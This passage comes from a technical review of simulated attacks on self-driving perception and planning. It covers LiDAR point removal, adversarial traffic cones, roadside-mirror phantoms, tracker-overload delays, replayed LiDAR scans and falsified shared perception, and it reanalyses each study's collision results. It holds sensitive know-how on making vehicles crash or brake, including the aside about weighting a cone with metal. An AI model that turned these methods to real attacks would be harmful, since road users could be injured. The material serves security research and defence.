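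The phantom in this test was in front of a real car. The researchers had also wanted to test one behind the car, since their perception tests suggested that this position was more vulnerable. They dropped the plan because Apollo made almost no evasive manoeuvres, even when they sent a car straight towards it and gave it perfect object data. The dangerous swerve they expect in the intersection scenario is therefore untested, and a stack with Apollo's limitations might not attempt one.

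### Hiding real objects while the vehicle drives

The simulation by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues is the closest to a fully closed loop among the driving experiments in this section. They ran Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL and removed points from the simulated LiDAR data in real time, so the vehicle's response affected what it detected next.

In each scenario, the vehicle started from rest and drove at up to 32 km/h towards a stationary car or a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The obstacle stood in one of five positions across the road. The attack began when the vehicle was 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 metres away and removed every point in a sector either 5 or 10 degrees wide. Without the attack, Apollo slowed evenly and stopped more than 10 metres before the obstacle, so the 10-metre setting never took effect.

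Under attack, the vehicle accelerated towards its top speed instead of slowing down, and could hit the obstacle even if the obstacle later reappeared. The researchers report that a collision could occur even when the obstacle was inside the removed sector for only 40 percent of the driving time. They don't say how many runs ended in a collision, so the study doesn't show how often removal causes a crash.

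The 40 percent figure also says little about danger on its own. What matters is how far away the obstacle is when it reappears. A sector with angle $\Delta\theta$ covers a width of

$$w = 2d\,\sin(\Delta\theta/2)$$

at distance $d$. It therefore covers less of the obstacle as the vehicle approaches. If the sector is centred on the obstacle, the distances at which the edges begin to reappear are as follows.

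| Obstacle | 5-degree sector | 10-degree sector |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide | 5.7 m | 2.9 m |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 20.6 m | 10.3 m |

A vehicle travelling at 32 km/h needs at least 5.3 metres to stop when braking at 7.5 m/s². If the tracker needs four scans at 10 scans per second, the vehicle travels another 3.6 metres before it brakes, so it needs about 9 metres in total. A 5-degree sector is therefore enough to make a collision with a pedestrian likely. This is consistent with one of the simulations, in which Apollo detected the pedestrian too late to stop.

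If the attack removes points from a 5-degree sector, a car hidden there should reappear in time to avoid a collision, and with a 10-degree sector it should reappear only just in time. But the detector may need points from more than the car's edges to detect it. In the study's tests on KITTI scenes, Apollo's average confidence in a car fell below the detection threshold with a 15-degree sector, although removing every point took 24 degrees. The study gives the condition for avoiding a collision as $d < v^2/2a$, but the inequality sign is reversed.

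A camera does not necessarily prevent the collision. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three fusion models on KITTI scenes and found that spoofing a 4-degree sector of the LiDAR's view cut each model's pedestrian detection rate from between 63 and 80 percent to 4 percent. The Autoware model confirms an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it discards a pedestrian whom only the camera detects. The researchers state that their simulation also combined objects tracked separately by camera and LiDAR. A stack that braked for every object detected by either sensor might have stopped.

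The simulation's main weakness is its assumption that the attack removes every point in the sector. In a physical test, the researchers drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away. The attack removed all of the cone's points 83.6 percent of the time and at least 90 percent of them 92.7 percent of the time. The scans in which some points remained might not be enough to prevent a crash. If each scan had an independent 16.4 percent chance of detecting the cone, four consecutive detections would occur in only about 3 percent of five-second approaches. The test did not examine whether the laser could stay on target at 32 km/h, which is the greater uncertainty.

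### Recent tests that stop at detection

Some of the newest studies report only detection results, even though these methods for testing driving outcomes exist. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose deceiving the camera and the LiDAR at once, so that both appear to detect the same object. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each of 400 KITTI images and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The perception system detected 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 percent), including 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians.

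Khan and Hasan conclude that the phantoms got past fusion because the sensors agreed. They report no comparison with only the LiDAR points added, so their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Their system uses PointPillars, a detector that Hallyburton and colleagues classify as LiDAR-only and found vulnerable without any change to the camera image. Khan and Hasan say their version adds camera features to the points, but it is uncertain how much the inserted pictures contributed.

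The effect on driving is even less certain. Confidence scores averaged 0.75 for the detected cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians, and Khan and Hasan argue that later modules would treat such detections as credible. But each test used a single scene, with no tracker or planner. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would need to decelerate at 2.8 to 5.6 m/s² to stop before a stationary phantom 20 to 40 metres away, so the response could range from ordinary braking to a hard stop. If the phantom lasted for only one scan, the vehicle would probably not react. The researchers also inserted the false data digitally and have not built the equipment to deceive both sensors.

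*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions that a tracker faces. It is a benchmark built from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded sensor data. In each drive, blocks of 32 normal scans alternate with blocks of 32 attacked scans, so each attack lasts about 3.2 seconds. The researchers tested nine detectors, including four that combine several scans and one that combines LiDAR with a camera.

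Phantom cars fooled the detectors in 7 to 54 percent of cases, and removal attacks hid real vehicles in 50 to 100 percent. Detectors that performed better on normal data tended to resist removal attacks better but were more easily fooled by phantoms. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is training, in which developers often paste copies of real objects into other scans to provide more examples. A detector trained this way may learn to accept objects that don't fit their surroundings.

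The table gives the results for four of the detectors, with phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points fixed at one place on the road. The middle column is a calculated estimate, not a result from the study, of how often a phantom would create a track within 32 scans. It assumes that the tracker needs four consecutive detections and that scans are independent.

| Detector | Phantom detected (%) | Estimated chance of a track (%) | Real vehicle hidden, 10° / 60° sector (%) |
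|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one scan | 32 | 19 | 90 / 77 |
| LoGoNet, one scan and camera | 37 | 31 | 84 / 68 |
| PTT, 32 scans | 50 | 66 | 68 / 50 |
| MSF, 8 scans | 54 | 76 | 72 / 54 |

MSF detects phantoms less than twice as often as CenterPoint, but the estimated chance of a track is about four times as high with MSF. This is a large difference for the planner, although the true figures depend on how strongly errors correlate from one scan to the next.

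LoGoNet's results also suggest that cameras protect some fusion networks better than others against simple phantoms. With only 100 to 200 false points, LoGoNet detected 11 to 20 percent of phantoms as real objects, compared with the 5 percent that Hallyburton and colleagues found for most of their fusion networks. However, the two studies used different data and placed the phantoms differently.

Giving a detector several scans does not replace a tracker. In one removal test, a four-scan version of CenterPoint missed the vehicle about 47 percent of the time when only the current scan was attacked, and about 90 percent when all four were. When the current scan was normal but the other three were still attacked, the miss rate fell to about 15 percent. Detection therefore recovers almost immediately after the attack ends, and the remaining delay comes mostly from the tracker.

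ATLAS's success rates measure danger imperfectly. A detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70 percent of their combined volume. A planner might still brake for a box that is slightly off, so the removal rates probably overstate the danger and the phantom rates understate it. The removal rates also exclude scans in which the simulated laser failed to fire. On a real approach, the detector could find the vehicle in those scans.

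The benchmark also includes phantoms that stay at a fixed distance ahead of the vehicle. Detectors accepted these less often than phantoms fixed to the road (7 to 39 percent, compared with 14 to 54 percent). Implausible motion cannot fully explain this, because the difference also appears in detectors that process one scan at a time. However, the motion greatly affects how a planner responds. A phantom that stays 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s looks like a car driving at the same speed, so the vehicle may only slow down a little to increase the gap. If the phantom is fixed to the road at that distance, the vehicle has to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop before reaching it.

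## Physical objects and mirrors placed in the simulated road

The LiDAR studies in the previous section added or removed points in the sensor data. Other studies placed the object used for the attack in the virtual world. One used a misshapen traffic cone that the vehicle fails to detect, and another used a roadside mirror that makes the vehicle brake for its own reflection.

### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

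A sticker can fool a camera but barely affects the LiDAR points. An object's shape affects both sensors, so Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape. They took a digital model of a one-metre traffic cone and moved the points that define its surface by up to 2 cm along each axis. The result looks like a slightly battered cone. To find a shape that works, they solved

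$$\min_{S^a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S^a,S)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(S^a,S)\le\epsilon ,$$

where $S$ is the normal cone and $S^a$ the altered one. The loss $\mathcal{L}_a$ is small when the detectors have little confidence that an object is there, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the surface smooth enough to print. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the shape may depart from the original. Averaging over random shifts and rotations $t$ helps the shape work from different distances and angles.

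This search needs gradients, which measure how a small change in shape changes the detectors' confidence. Apollo's LiDAR detector groups points into cells, so a tiny movement has no effect until a point crosses a cell boundary. Cao and colleagues replaced this abrupt change with a smooth approximation. They made 100 test scenes by inserting the cone 7 metres ahead of the vehicle in KITTI recordings, and the full method hid it in all of them. The precise shape matters a great deal, since random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8 percent of the scenes. A search without gradients hid it in 9 percent.

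They then placed one of these cones in the centre of a single-lane road in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo 5.0 drove towards it at 30 km/h, using simulated camera and LiDAR data. The vehicle hit the cone in all 100 runs. In another 100 runs with a normal cone, it stopped every time.

### Why fusion and tracking did not help

Apollo runs separate networks on the camera and LiDAR data and combines their detections using fixed rules, so it cannot detect an object that both networks miss. The loss $\mathcal{L}_a$ therefore adds up the confidence of both networks. In the simulation logs, both networks had already missed the cone before fusion in every frame.

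Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates, as in an earlier example, is correct only if their errors are independent. Here the same dents cause both errors, so the camera offers little protection against the LiDAR's mistake.

The tracker made no difference either, because it never had a track to maintain. A few stray detections would probably not have changed this. In the KITTI scenes, both detectors missed the cone more than 95 percent of the time at distances between 5 and 35 metres. At 30 km/h and 10 frames per second, the vehicle has about 36 frames between 35 metres and its minimum braking distance of 4.6 metres (at 7.5 m/s²). If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of a detection, four detections in a row would occur in about one approach in 5,000.

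The same calculation suggests that some defences may work better in a moving vehicle than on single frames. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66 percent without making normal cones harder to detect, which Cao and colleagues considered insufficient. But if at least one sensor detects the cone in 34 percent of frames, a tracker that needs four consecutive detections would start tracking it in about 26 percent of approaches if frames are independent, and in 98 percent if detections and misses come in blocks of four. Cao and colleagues did not test the defence in the driving simulation, and an attacker could design a cone to withstand the smoothing.

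### What the 100 collisions leave open

All 100 independent runs ended in a collision, so the true collision rate is at least 97 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This estimate applies only to one cone on one road at one speed. The runs differed slightly because of randomness in the simulator and delayed or lost sensor messages, but the researchers didn't vary the weather, the road layout or the cone's position. The road had no second lane and no other traffic.

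The attack also requires full knowledge of the detectors. When the researchers tested altered toy cars against combinations of networks the cars weren't designed to fool, the success rate fell to about 75 percent on average. Apollo 5.0 used the same detectors as version 5.5, the newest at the time, but the result may not apply to later releases. The study didn't test stacks that use a neural network for fusion, or stacks with radar.

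The evidence from real sensors is weaker than the simulation result. Cao and colleagues printed a 75-centimetre cube with an altered shape and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. An older Apollo detector found the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 scans for an ordinary box. That test used no camera. To test both sensors together, the researchers placed a miniature cone on a printed road, and both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions. At full scale, these positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres, too close for a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h to stop. The attack therefore remains untested with a real camera and LiDAR together at the longer distances where detecting the object could still prevent a crash.

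The collision rate counts contact with the cone, but hitting an ordinary plastic cone may do little damage. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fill the cone with metal, so that it weighs more than 100 kg, or put nails behind it. The simulation did not measure the resulting damage.

Newer software makes it easier to test more objects and scenes. *MetAdv* (2025), a testing platform built on CARLA, includes ten physical attacks. It uses one renderer to draw adversarial camouflage on objects and CARLA's renderer to draw the rest of the scene. It can also send the simulation's control commands to a real vehicle.

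### A roadside mirror and the vehicle's own reflection

Cao and colleagues also warn that even if a separate emergency brake stopped the vehicle before the cone, a car behind might rear-end it. Their simulation could not show this because the road had no other traffic. Needless braking also risks a rear-end collision.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, introduced an attack that causes such braking with ordinary mirrors. A pulse from the LiDAR strikes a mirror beside the road, bounces onto the vehicle's own body and returns the same way. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is at distance $d_{LM}$ and the reflected object is a further $d_{MS}$ from the mirror, the sensor records a point at

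$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

in the direction of the mirror. Many such points form a copy of the vehicle behind the mirror, where nothing stands. Unlike spoofed laser returns, these echoes come from the sensor's own pulses.

Yahia and colleagues tested the effect on traffic in CARLA. They measured real mirror phantoms, fitted formulas for their position and number of points, and added matching clusters to the simulated LiDAR data instead of simulating the reflection. CARLA's built-in driving agent braked from over 25 km/h to zero in about a second, and a following car hit it. The same happened with all three combinations of mirror size, angle and distance they list. They report no matching runs without a phantom, and the agent is much simpler than a full driving stack. They also observed needless stops on a real vehicle, which a later section covers.

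*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, simulated the reflection itself and used Autoware to drive. CARLA's LiDAR does not simulate mirror reflections, so the team added a second virtual LiDAR at the mirror image of the original. The software keeps a point from this second sensor only if the beam would have passed through the mirror's surface, then places it at the distance the original sensor would have measured. Real objects in front of the mirror hide the phantom, and the mirror hides whatever is behind it. When they compared the simulation with a real mirror indoors, the measured points around the phantom were a median of 6 cm from the nearest simulated point.

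The main experiment had 80 episodes at one junction, ten for each of four conditions at each of two mirror angles.

| Condition | Episodes with a stop | Median lowest speed at the two angles (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No mirror, defence on | 0 of 20 | 1.92 and 2.00 |
| Mirror board present, reflection off | 0 of 20 | 1.98 and 2.05 |
| Attack | 20 of 20 | 0 and 0 |
| Attack, defence on | 0 of 20 | 2.00 and 2.01 |

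The baseline runs, with the reflection switched off, rule out the board itself as the reason Autoware stopped.

At a mirror angle of 45 degrees, every attacked episode followed the same pattern. The detector classified the phantom as a car, the tracker rated its existence as almost certain, and the planner stopped the vehicle. As the vehicle approached, less of the phantom was visible in the mirror. The detector's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.35, and the tracker deleted the phantom's track even though each scan still contained more than 100 phantom points. The vehicle then moved off again. The median halt was 0.88 seconds, and no halt at either angle lasted two seconds.

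The 20 stops in 20 episodes show a repeatable effect in two favourable arrangements. Bouferroum and colleagues chose angles that, at this junction, would keep the mirror out of the vehicle's way and its reflection in view long enough. Episodes with the same condition and angle differed only in the software's start-up timing. Autoware received object detections only from the LiDAR detector, so the experiment does not show how a stack with cameras would respond.

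### Why the following car crashes

Bouferroum and colleagues then added a car behind the vehicle in the 45-degree test. The car hit the vehicle in all five episodes with the attack. There were no crashes in the five episodes without a mirror or the four with the reflection switched off.

The following car reacts 1.75 seconds after the vehicle ahead brakes, which is within the range measured for drivers facing unexpected events. It keeps a gap of 2 metres when stationary. The study does not give the car's gap while moving, although the crash depends on it.

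Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$ and can brake equally hard. The following car continues at full speed for its reaction time $\tau$, then needs the same braking distance as the car ahead. If the car ahead stays where it stopped, the gap must therefore be at least

$$g = v\tau .$$

In the simulation, the vehicle ahead soon moves off again, but this reduces the required gap by only about 30 cm at each speed in the table below. This figure assumes that both cars brake at 6 m/s², that the reaction time is 1.75 seconds, and that the vehicle ahead stands still for 0.88 seconds, then accelerates at 1 m/s².

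The table compares the required gap with the gap a driver might keep, assumed here to be 2 metres plus the distance travelled in a fixed time, called the headway. These calculations are illustrative and are not results from the study.

| Speed (km/h) | Gap needed, 1 s reaction (m) | Gap needed, 1.75 s reaction (m) | Gap kept, 1 s headway (m) | Gap kept, 1.5 s headway (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
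| 20 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 14.5 |

At 20 km/h, a driver with a headway of one second crashes if they react in 1.75 seconds but stops in time if they react in one second. A headway of 1.5 seconds is just enough for the slower reaction, provided the driver brakes as hard as the car ahead. If the driver brakes at only 3 m/s², they would need 11.1 metres and would crash.

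At 8 km/h, neither headway leads to a crash. So the simulated vehicle was probably travelling faster than that before it braked, or the car behind was following more closely or braking more gently than in the table. The following car had the same settings in all five crashes, so they show that a short halt can cause a rear-end collision, but not how often it would in real traffic.

The choice of model for the following driver can even rule out a crash. Bouferroum and colleagues cite *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) for their following car. Treiber and colleagues point out that some other well-known car-following models produce no accidents, so with one of those the same halt would have led to no collisions.

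They also cite *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2006), which found that simulated drivers who look several vehicles ahead and anticipate how traffic will move can avoid accidents even when their reaction time is longer than their headway. Looking ahead would help less with a phantom, because the driver behind would see an empty road and have no reason to expect braking.

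### The same episodes with the defence on

MirrorGuard is a filter that removes phantom points before they reach the detector. It looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors, then for objects that appear to lie behind them. Since a mirror is opaque, the LiDAR can't have detected such an object directly. The filter also checks whether the object persists over several scans and whether it is unusually dark, because the pulse loses energy at each of its two reflections.

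With the filter on, the vehicle did not stop in any of the 20 attacked episodes, and the following car did not crash in any of five episodes. MirrorGuard removed more than 98 percent of the phantom points. At 45 degrees, the 22 to 40 points left in each episode never formed a track. When the researchers made the phantom about twice as bright to weaken the darkness check, the vehicle still did not stop in any of ten episodes.

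The filter holds back points from suspicious directions until it has checked them, so they reach Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan instead of 0.13. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. On real recordings, the filter held back only about 5 percent of each scan, but those points could include a real pedestrian near a shop window or another reflective surface. The closed-loop test did not include such a case, so it shows that the filter prevents these phantom stops, but not whether the delay ever causes a late reaction to a real obstacle.

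### The missed cone and the brief phantom compared

Apollo had no chance to recover from missing the cone. In the mirror test, Autoware did recover, and with no car following, the attack only made it stop for less than two seconds. When one following car was added, the same attack caused a crash in every episode. The collision rate therefore depends partly on which other vehicles the researchers include, so a study with no traffic behind the vehicle should also report how hard the vehicle brakes.

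A faster recovery might not have prevented the rear-end crashes. Under the assumptions used for the table, a driver following at 20 km/h with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds would have needed a gap of 8.4 metres even if the vehicle had moved off the instant it stopped, and a one-second headway leaves only 7.6 metres. To protect that driver, the stack has to reject the phantom before it brakes, or brake more gently while the detection is still uncertain.

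## Delayed and falsified sensor data in closed-loop simulation

The filter that prevented phantom stops in the mirror experiment also delayed some LiDAR points by more than half a second. An attacker can cause such delays deliberately, so that perception detects an object correctly but too late. If vehicles share sensor data, an attacker can also send false data without tampering with the victim's own sensors.

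### How delay becomes distance

If perception is late by $\tau$ seconds, a vehicle with speed $v$ travels

$$\Delta d = v\tau$$

before it can respond to what its sensors have recorded. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), half a second costs 6.9 metres. To stop in front of a stationary object, the vehicle's sensors must therefore pick it up at a distance of at least

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7.5 m/s² stops in 12.9 metres, or 19.8 metres if braking is delayed by 0.5 seconds. If an object comes into view 12.9 metres ahead, the delayed vehicle hits it at $\sqrt{2av\tau}$, or about 37 km/h, where $a$ is the deceleration, $v$ the initial speed and $\tau$ the delay.

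As in the stop-sign example, the same delay can be harmless if the vehicle has enough room to make up for a late start by braking harder. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that whether slow computation causes a failure depends on how much slack the system has, whether a limit or timeout cuts the delay short, and what the system does when a result arrives late.

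Steering probably tolerates less delay than stopping. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which involves no attacker, added delay to end-to-end driving networks. Collision rates were 0 to 25 percent with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, rose sharply at around 150, and reached 83 to 100 percent at 200. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels only 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds. Such a short delay likely causes collisions because a vehicle has to correct its steering constantly, and late corrections make it swing from side to side.

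### Overloading the tracker with false objects

*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team as ControlLoc, describes an attack that causes delay by giving the tracker too much work. In each frame, the tracker matches $K$ detected boxes to the $M$ tracks it already holds, which in the worst case takes time proportional to $KM^2$. Detectors usually cap the number of boxes, so the attack increases the number of tracks instead.

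The attacker projects a video of changing patterns onto surfaces near the vehicle. Each pattern makes the detector report many small false boxes, which are wide for some patterns and tall for others. Because the new boxes don't match existing tracks, the tracker creates more. Each pattern reappears before the tracker deletes the tracks from its last appearance, so the tracks accumulate. Few of them get enough consecutive detections to reach the planner. In one test on recorded video, the tracker held about 2,400 tracks but passed on an average of only four. If hundreds of false tracks reached the planner, it might stop the vehicle before it could crash.

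To measure the delay, the researchers projected the patterns in parking lots and filmed them from the viewpoint of a vehicle making a U-turn or a left turn. They then ran the videos through three trackers on three computers. Processing a frame took between 0.8 and 5.7 seconds and averaged 2.5 seconds. Two earlier attacks, Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack, caused average delays of 0.25 and 0.28 seconds when the researchers adapted them to the same projector.

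For its driving tests, SlowPerception injected the measured delay into perception instead of simulating the projector. It used the average delay for OC-SORT, the tracker that the attack slowed least. Calculated from the published measurements, that average is about 0.94 seconds for SlowPerception, 0.19 for SlowTrack and 0.10 for Phantom Sponges.

One scenario used Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, with another vehicle merging into the lane ahead. The metric was the number of collisions. The other scenario used PASS, a testing platform that works with CARLA, and the metric was how often the vehicle ran a stop sign. Each setting had ten runs.

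| Attack | Injected delay (s) | Collisions at 25 / 30 / 35 mph (%) | Stop-sign violations at 25 / 30 / 35 mph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowPerception | 0.94 | 80 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| SlowTrack | 0.19 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 0.10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

SlowPerception succeeded in 58 of 60 runs (97 percent). Ma and colleagues report an average of 0 percent for both earlier attacks, but their table includes two violations for SlowTrack, which makes its average about 3 percent. They list no runs without an attack. The Phantom Sponges runs partly make up for this, because the vehicle never failed with a delay of 0.10 seconds and so presumably drives well when it is not attacked.

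The near-zero result for SlowTrack applies only to the projected version. The original digital version could alter the whole camera image, and Ma and colleagues report that it affected driving.

A 0.94-second delay may not explain every violation. At 25 mph the vehicle travels 10.5 metres in that time and needs another 10.4 metres to stop when braking at 6.0 m/s², so it would have to detect the sign from about 21 metres away. In the earlier stop-sign study, YOLO v5 detected clean signs reliably from about 30 metres. Yet the vehicle under SlowPerception ran the sign in all ten runs at 25 mph.

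One possible reason is that slow processing also lowers the frame rate. If the tracker finishes only one frame every 0.94 seconds and needs four detections to create a track, the vehicle travels 42 metres before the track exists. Ma and colleagues don't state whether their injection reduced the frame rate or how hard the vehicle could brake.

It is also uncertain whether an attacker could cause this delay on the simulated roads. The measurements come from manoeuvres in parking lots, while the simulated vehicle drove at 25 to 35 mph on a sunny day. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that bright surroundings and a lack of suitable surfaces limit the attack, and they did not test it on a real automated vehicle. The injected delay also leaves out the few phantoms that reach the planner, and these might make the vehicle brake early.

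They suggest limiting the number of tracks as a defence but did not test this. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limits on the work that enters a computationally intensive stage and limits on the results that leave it. To keep the delay down here, the limit would have to apply before matching. Limiting the results would barely help, since most of the false tracks never leave the tracker. If the limit before matching is too low, though, the tracker may lose real objects in heavy traffic.

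### Old LiDAR scans with new timestamps

Slow computation leaves the timestamps correct, so the software can in principle tell how old its data is and predict where objects have moved since. DejaVu, the attack by Shahriar and colleagues, prevents this by giving old data a new timestamp.

Their tests on recorded data show that detection scores poorly reflect the danger of delay. Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame cut the fusion model MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. The score can fall this far even if the model still detects the cars, because the KITTI benchmark normally requires a car's predicted box to overlap its true position by 70 percent. In the first section's example, a scan one cycle late displaced a car by 1.5 metres, which would reduce the overlap of a four-metre box to 45 percent.

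The tracking score, by contrast, was not sensitive enough to delay. It fell by only 1.4 percent when both sensors were late by the same five frames. At KITTI's ten frames per second, that is half a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres.

For the driving test, Shahriar and colleagues ran Autoware in the AWSIM simulator on a map of Tokyo's Nishishinjuku district. Autoware's modules exchange data through the messaging software ROS 2, which does not verify senders by default. A malicious program posed as the vehicle's three LiDARs. It recorded their scans and resent old ones with new timestamps, each just before the next genuine scan was due. Autoware then often used the old scan instead of the genuine one.

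In one case, Autoware failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection, and the vehicle hit it head-on. In another, the old scans showed a vehicle that had already passed, and Autoware made an emergency stop on a clear road. The old scans also disturbed Autoware's estimate of its own position, and in a third case the vehicle drifted into a kerb.

Shahriar and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, and they report no benign runs or failed attempts, so their results show that such outcomes are possible but not how often they occur. They also don't state how old the replayed scans were. If the vehicle and the truck were travelling towards each other, each at 50 km/h, a scan half a second old would show the truck 13.9 metres too far away. That could make the vehicle brake too late, but failing to detect the truck at all probably requires older scans, from before it came into clear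 view.

The simulation also doesn't test the mismatch between camera and LiDAR data that the attack exploits in the fusion models. The simulated vehicle's only camera was for traffic lights, and Autoware detected other road users mainly with LiDAR. The result therefore shows that outdated LiDAR data can cause a crash when the driving stack relies mainly on LiDAR. A stack that also used cameras to detect vehicles might have braked for the truck.

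### Shifting a car in shared perception

In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects that the others block from its view. An attacker can use this channel to cause delay, as in *CP-FREEZER* (2025), or to falsify an object's position, as in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026).

In the attacked systems, each vehicle processes its LiDAR data into a grid of numerical features and sends this grid to the others. The attacker calculates what the LiDAR would have recorded if a real car stood slightly to one side, converts the result into features and amplifies them so that they outweigh the features from honest vehicles. A small neural network makes final corrections. The calculation takes about 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough to repeat while driving.

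Each shift is at most half a metre, too small for most existing defences to detect. Over three attacked frames in recorded drives, the shifts added up to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which led to an average prediction error of about 3 to 5 metres. In 19 to 50 percent of scenarios from a simulated dataset, the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, which Zhang and colleagues treat as close enough to trigger emergency braking. With data from real vehicles, the figure was 7 to 11 percent. One likely reason is that the other cars were farther away to begin with.

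They then ran a closed-loop simulation in CARLA. The victim vehicle used shared perception, a tracker, a predictor and adaptive cruise control, and the attacker drove the only other vehicle that shared data.

In 12 tests, the attack shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked on 9 of the 12 roads, all of which it had driven without braking when there was no attack. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, in one second. This is a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as hard braking. In the worst case, the victim slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h. The reported results don't include a following car, so they don't show whether this braking would cause a rear-end collision.

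In ten other tests, a stopped car partly blocked the lane, and the attack made it appear to be out of the way. Braking came late in 4 of the 10 cases, and the time-to-collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. Values below 1.5 seconds also occur in ordinary braking, but at 22 km/h, even a vehicle braking at 7.5 m/s² can't avoid a collision once the value is below about 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, the vehicle was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 60 centimetres, or 0.1 seconds, from the car. Zhang and colleagues also describe two collisions at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h, but don't state how many of the ten cases ended in a collision.

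The rates are imprecise because there were so few tests. Assuming the tests were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 43 to 95 percent for false braking and 12 to 74 percent for late braking. The attacker also made several attempts to find one that worked, and the victim did not always brake again when the researchers repeated a successful case.

### Where the failed attacks stopped

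Zhang and colleagues also examined attacks that failed. The perception network divides the road into 0.4-metre cells, so a shift smaller than a cell may hardly change the detected position. In one recorded drive, the tracker's Kalman filter smoothed away almost all of the remaining error, and the predicted path never came closer than 6.85 metres to the victim. In another, the attack caused an average prediction error of 6.64 metres, but the false path curved away from the victim.

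In CARLA, the planner's margins stopped an attack that had got past tracking and prediction. A car appeared to be moving into the victim's lane, but it was far enough ahead that the cruise control did not treat it as a close vehicle in that lane, and the victim continued at 23.2 km/h. In another test, the attack shifted the apparent position of the stopped car, but the victim still braked with room to spare.

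In a further test, the attacker altered only every other frame. In one of the unaltered frames, perception placed the stopped car back in the lane, so the victim stopped safely, with a minimum time-to-collision of 1.86 seconds. An attacker who wants to hide an obstacle may therefore have to alter almost every frame, while causing false braking takes only a few successful frames at the right moment.

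Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called PoseGuard. For each object that could affect the victim's path, it compares the features that different vehicles send for the surrounding area. It detected the attack in all 22 CARLA tests, but in only 49 to 84 percent of recorded scenarios. PoseGuard only raises an alarm, and the researchers leave the vehicle's response to future work, so the tests don't show that it would prevent a collision.

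### What each attacker needs

| Study | Access | Required knowledge | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | A projector near the vehicle, for example on another car or a drone | The detector in full, and typical tracker settings | Collision or violation in 58 of 60 runs |
| Shahriar and colleagues | A connection to the vehicle's internal network | The sensors, the network and the timing of messages | Demonstrations without rates |
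| Zhang and colleagues | A vehicle that takes part in data sharing | The shared perception model, but not the victim's tracker, predictor or planner | False braking on 9 of 12 roads, late braking in 4 of 10 cases |

SlowPerception does not require breaking into the system, but its patterns must be made for the detector they target. Patterns made for YOLO v5 caused almost no delay with YOLO v3 or v4. Patterns trained on all three versions delayed each version by at least three seconds when the researchers inserted them digitally.

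DejaVu requires the deepest access, which an attacker might get through the vehicle's diagnostic port, a remotely exploitable flaw or a tampered component. Someone who can impersonate a LiDAR could presumably also send false object lists or control commands, which would be a more direct way to cause a crash. But old scans contain genuine data, so a defence that looks for implausible sensor data is unlikely to detect them.

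If ROS 2 verified senders, it could block the impersonation used in the Autoware test. This would not stop the attack on shared perception, because that attacker has a valid identity and falsifies only its own data. The shared-perception attack works only against vehicles that use shared data, and only when another car is in a suitable position near the victim.

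## Searching planners for harmless objects that make a vehicle stop

In the attacks covered so far, the planner acts on wrong or outdated information about the road. A vehicle can also stop unnecessarily when its perception is correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for ordinary objects, such as a cardboard box beside the road, that make a planner stop although the road is passable. Their search tool, PlanFuzz, found nine flaws in planners from Apollo and Autoware.

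### Semantic denial of service

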